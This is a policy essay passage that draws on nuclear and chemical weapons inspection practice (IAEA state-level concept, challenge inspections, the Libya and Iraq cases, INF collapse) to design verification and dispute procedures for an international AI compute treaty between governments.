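The IAEA also has to decide where to look, and between 2012 and 2014 its members argued about how much judgement that should involve. Originally, the number of inspections depended mainly on the type and amount of material at each plant. Under the "state-level concept", the secretariat considers everything it knows about a country, works out how that country could plausibly obtain material for a bomb, and concentrates on those routes. For example, according to Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of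 Unintended Consequences*, if the Agency is confident that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, it can visit an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times.

Russia led the objections when the secretariat planned to extend the method to more countries, and Brazil, Argentina and Iran were among the other critics. They worried that evaluating a whole state was subjective, so two countries with identical plants might be treated differently because analysts trusted only one of them. Russia also objected to using foreign intelligence, which the country concerned could neither see nor challenge. Some members complained that the secretariat was changing the system without the Board's approval.

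The secretariat answered in a 2013 report and a longer one in 2014, after several rounds of meetings with members. It promised that the concept would create no new rights or duties. Inspectors would use a fixed list of objective factors, such as the country's nuclear industry and the competence of its national authority, and would exclude political considerations. They would check outside information against other sources and let the country clarify any inconsistency. The Board took note of this in September 2014, and the work continued.

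These assurances largely answered the complaint about new powers. They were less convincing on subjectivity, because one of the listed factors was how well a country cooperated, which is a matter of opinion. An AI inspectorate would need similar judgements to choose which data centres to visit. It should use them only for that purpose, so that a suspicious official could send inspectors to a site but not influence what they reported finding there.

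### Evidence from other governments

Governments can mislead an inspectorate by withholding intelligence as well as by supplying it. Findlay recounts that American and British specialists visited more than ten sites in Libya in 2003 without telling the IAEA. The agency learned of the two governments' talks with Libya only when all three announced the result that December. ElBaradei protested, and then had to stop the two governments from removing the equipment before his inspectors had examined it. They agreed to leave it under IAEA seal until the inspectors had finished. The same two governments had been quick to share their suspicions about Iraq, including those based on the forged Niger documents.

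The number of governments making a claim matters less than the number that reached it independently. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret data centre. An intelligence agency then reports one, and such reports are four times as likely when the site exists as when it does not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. If a second agency reports the same thing from its own sources, the odds rise to 16:9, or 64%. If the second agency was only repeating the first, the chance stays at 31%.

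An AI agreement should therefore let the inspectorate use any tip to decide where to look, but restrict what can appear in a finding. A government that wants its evidence in a finding should give inspectors the original and explain in confidence how it obtained it. Inspectors should confirm the claim with at least one source of their own. The government supplying the evidence may remove details that would identify an informant, but the accused state should see enough to answer it. If the supplying government refuses these conditions, the tip can still lead to a visit, but any finding has to rest on what inspectors see there.

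Intelligence agencies will dislike these conditions and will sometimes withhold good evidence. That loss matters, but less than it seems to, because most useful tips include a location that inspectors can check.

### Why nobody asks for challenge inspections

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection at any site in another member's territory. The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets but may not refuse the inspection. The 41-member Executive Council can stop an abusive request only with a three-quarters majority, so at least 31 members would have to vote against it. As written, this is one of the strongest inspection rights in any treaty, but no member is publicly known to have used it since the convention took effect in 1997.

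Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that formal challenge inspections go unused when the violator is backed by a great power. That fits Syria, which Russia protected in the Security Council, but Russia could not have blocked an inspection with one vote out of 41. Other reasons probably matter too. The accuser must make its charge openly and may have to reveal intelligence. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed, and the accused looks innocent and may demand an inspection in return.

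Governments also have less confrontational options, such as written questions, which commit them to much less than demanding an inspection does. In 2021, 45 states used the Chemical Weapons Convention to send Russia questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a stricter procedure. An accuser would need at least 30 of the 51 council members to approve an inspection. No one has used this procedure either, because the treaty has never entered into force, as Mayhew and colleagues note.

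Andersson Sundén and colleagues also examined who does the inspecting, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties to inspect each other 95% of the time and on an institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution 47.4% of the time. Precedent therefore suggests that in a treaty between the United States and China, each side would inspect the other and make any accusations itself. This would suit two governments that trust no one else, but other countries would have no neutral account of who was right.

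### Triggers that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in computing should trigger inspections automatically, so that inspections do not depend on a government willing to accuse. No state would have to risk a quarrel by requesting an inspection, and a powerful patron could not discourage anyone from requesting one.

False alarms make the simplest version, an inspection after every alarm, unworkable. With the detector in the earlier example, 100,000 computing jobs would trigger about 1,000 inspections, a third of the IAEA's annual total, and about 990 of them would find nothing wrong. An honest state could probably accept a system in which an alarm triggered only a written question, and inspectors visited only after a second, independent test had also flagged the job. Inspectors would then make about 19 visits and find a violation on nine.

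Somebody also has to set the threshold for a trigger. If every late nuclear report had automatically led to an inspection, inspectors would have gone to Brazil about every second day. If inspections had been required only when more than half of a country's reports were late, Brazil would have had none, but Thailand would have been inspected, and so would Syria, which had only two reports to send and was late with both. Governments would argue about thresholds as they now argue about accusations, but they would have to do so before they knew which countries would exceed them.

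Goldschmidt suggests a milder automatic rule. Whenever the Director General sends the Board a special report on one country, the Board should treat it as a report of non-compliance unless otherwise stated. Goldschmidt thinks officials would be unlikely to hide serious breaches in the annual report to avoid that label, because a cover-up that later came to light would ruin the Agency's credibility.

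### A procedure for a disputed AI finding

The following procedure combines nuclear and chemical practice with the checks proposed for AI. No government or institution has proposed it as a whole. The number of days is only illustrative.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspectorate questions the state in confidence and hands over every reading from the state's own site. The state must keep all relevant files and may not release or copy the disputed model. |
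| 7 | The state answers or declines to. |
| 21 | Two outside laboratories, one of them chosen by the state from an agreed list, finish repeating the analysis. A neutral data centre re-runs parts of the job. |
| 28 | A technical panel writes down what happened, how sure it is, and what it could not check. Anyone on the panel or in the laboratories who disagrees adds a signed dissent. |
| 35 | All members receive the finding, the dissents and the state's reply. |
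| 42 | The governing body votes for "breach", "no breach" or "unable to verify", and each member gives its reasons. |

The IAEA has come close to this speed. In 1993, 51 days passed between Blix's request for a special inspection in North Korea and the Board's finding. The case was easy to decide because North Korea had refused in writing. If a state cooperates, the laboratories may need longer.

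Six weeks is also long enough to finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, so the model has to stay where it is from the first day. As a precedent, the nuclear model agreement lets the Board demand "essential and urgent" action from a state at once, even during a formal dispute. Six weeks without releasing a model would be expensive for an innocent developer, so the inspectorate should impose the hold only after the second test and lift it as soon as a re-run confirms the declaration.

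The panel would describe facts and leave the word "breach" to governments. Since 2003 the IAEA secretariat has similarly not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance", and Findlay approves. The chief inspector should not decide alone. Jenkins recalls that ElBaradei openly tried to prevent a finding against Iran before the vote in September 2005, and thinks there would have been none if the decision had been ElBaradei's. Jenkins was hardly a neutral observer, since Britain was then leading the case against Iran with France and Germany. Governments have biases too, but if they receive the technical finding first, a government that votes "no breach" has to say whether it disputes the facts or accepts them and excuses the conduct.

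Dissents would help members judge how solid a finding is. American centrifuge experts doubted the claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes, and a similar disagreement inside an AI inspectorate should reach everyone who votes. An accused state will quote any dissent, which may tempt the panel to discourage them. Dissenters should therefore send their dissents directly to the members.

After the vote, a three-member tribunal could review the technical finding. The accused state would choose one member, the inspectorate would choose another, and those two members would choose the chair. This would give the state a neutral judge, which it lacks in the nuclear system. The vote would stay in force during the review, so the state could not use an appeal to gain time.

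### If the accused is a great power

Nuclear practice offers less experience of accusing great powers than of accusing states friendly to them, and little of the former, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at facilities they have offered. Russia and China could not stop the Board from acting against Syria and Iran, but they can veto sanctions in the Security Council. A permanent member could also veto sanctions against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but not from votes on sanctions.

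Two great powers can still accept intrusive checks from each other. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The highest scores go to US treaties with Moscow: 58.69 for START I, 56.84 for New START and 53.74 for the INF Treaty. The multilateral Biological Weapons Convention gets 18.82. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since each side could demand from the other what it had to accept. The scores depend on weights they chose, but almost any scale would rank treaties with resident inspectors above one with no inspectors.

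The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 despite good verification. Each side had accused the other of cheating, and their joint commission could not settle the matter. There was no outside body to repeat either side's analysis.

The United States and China might accept the first four weeks of the procedure because each would want the data and a second opinion if it were accused. They would be much less willing to let other governments vote on the result. If major decisions needed the consent of both, either could block a finding of breach against itself. The agreement should at least ensure that neither can stop the technical finding and any dissents from reaching all members.

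The main sanction would then be the rival's response. Under general treaty law, a serious breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it. An AI treaty could add a smaller step, such as allowing the other side one training run of the same size as the undeclared one. This would require no vote, and it might deter governments from hidden runs. But a mistaken finding would permit a run that the treaty was meant to prevent, so the rival should have to wait for the re-analysis.

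The countries that make advanced chips could stop selling them to most other states that violated the agreement, whatever the Security Council did. That would hurt Brazil or Saudi Arabia badly, China less, and the United States hardly at all.
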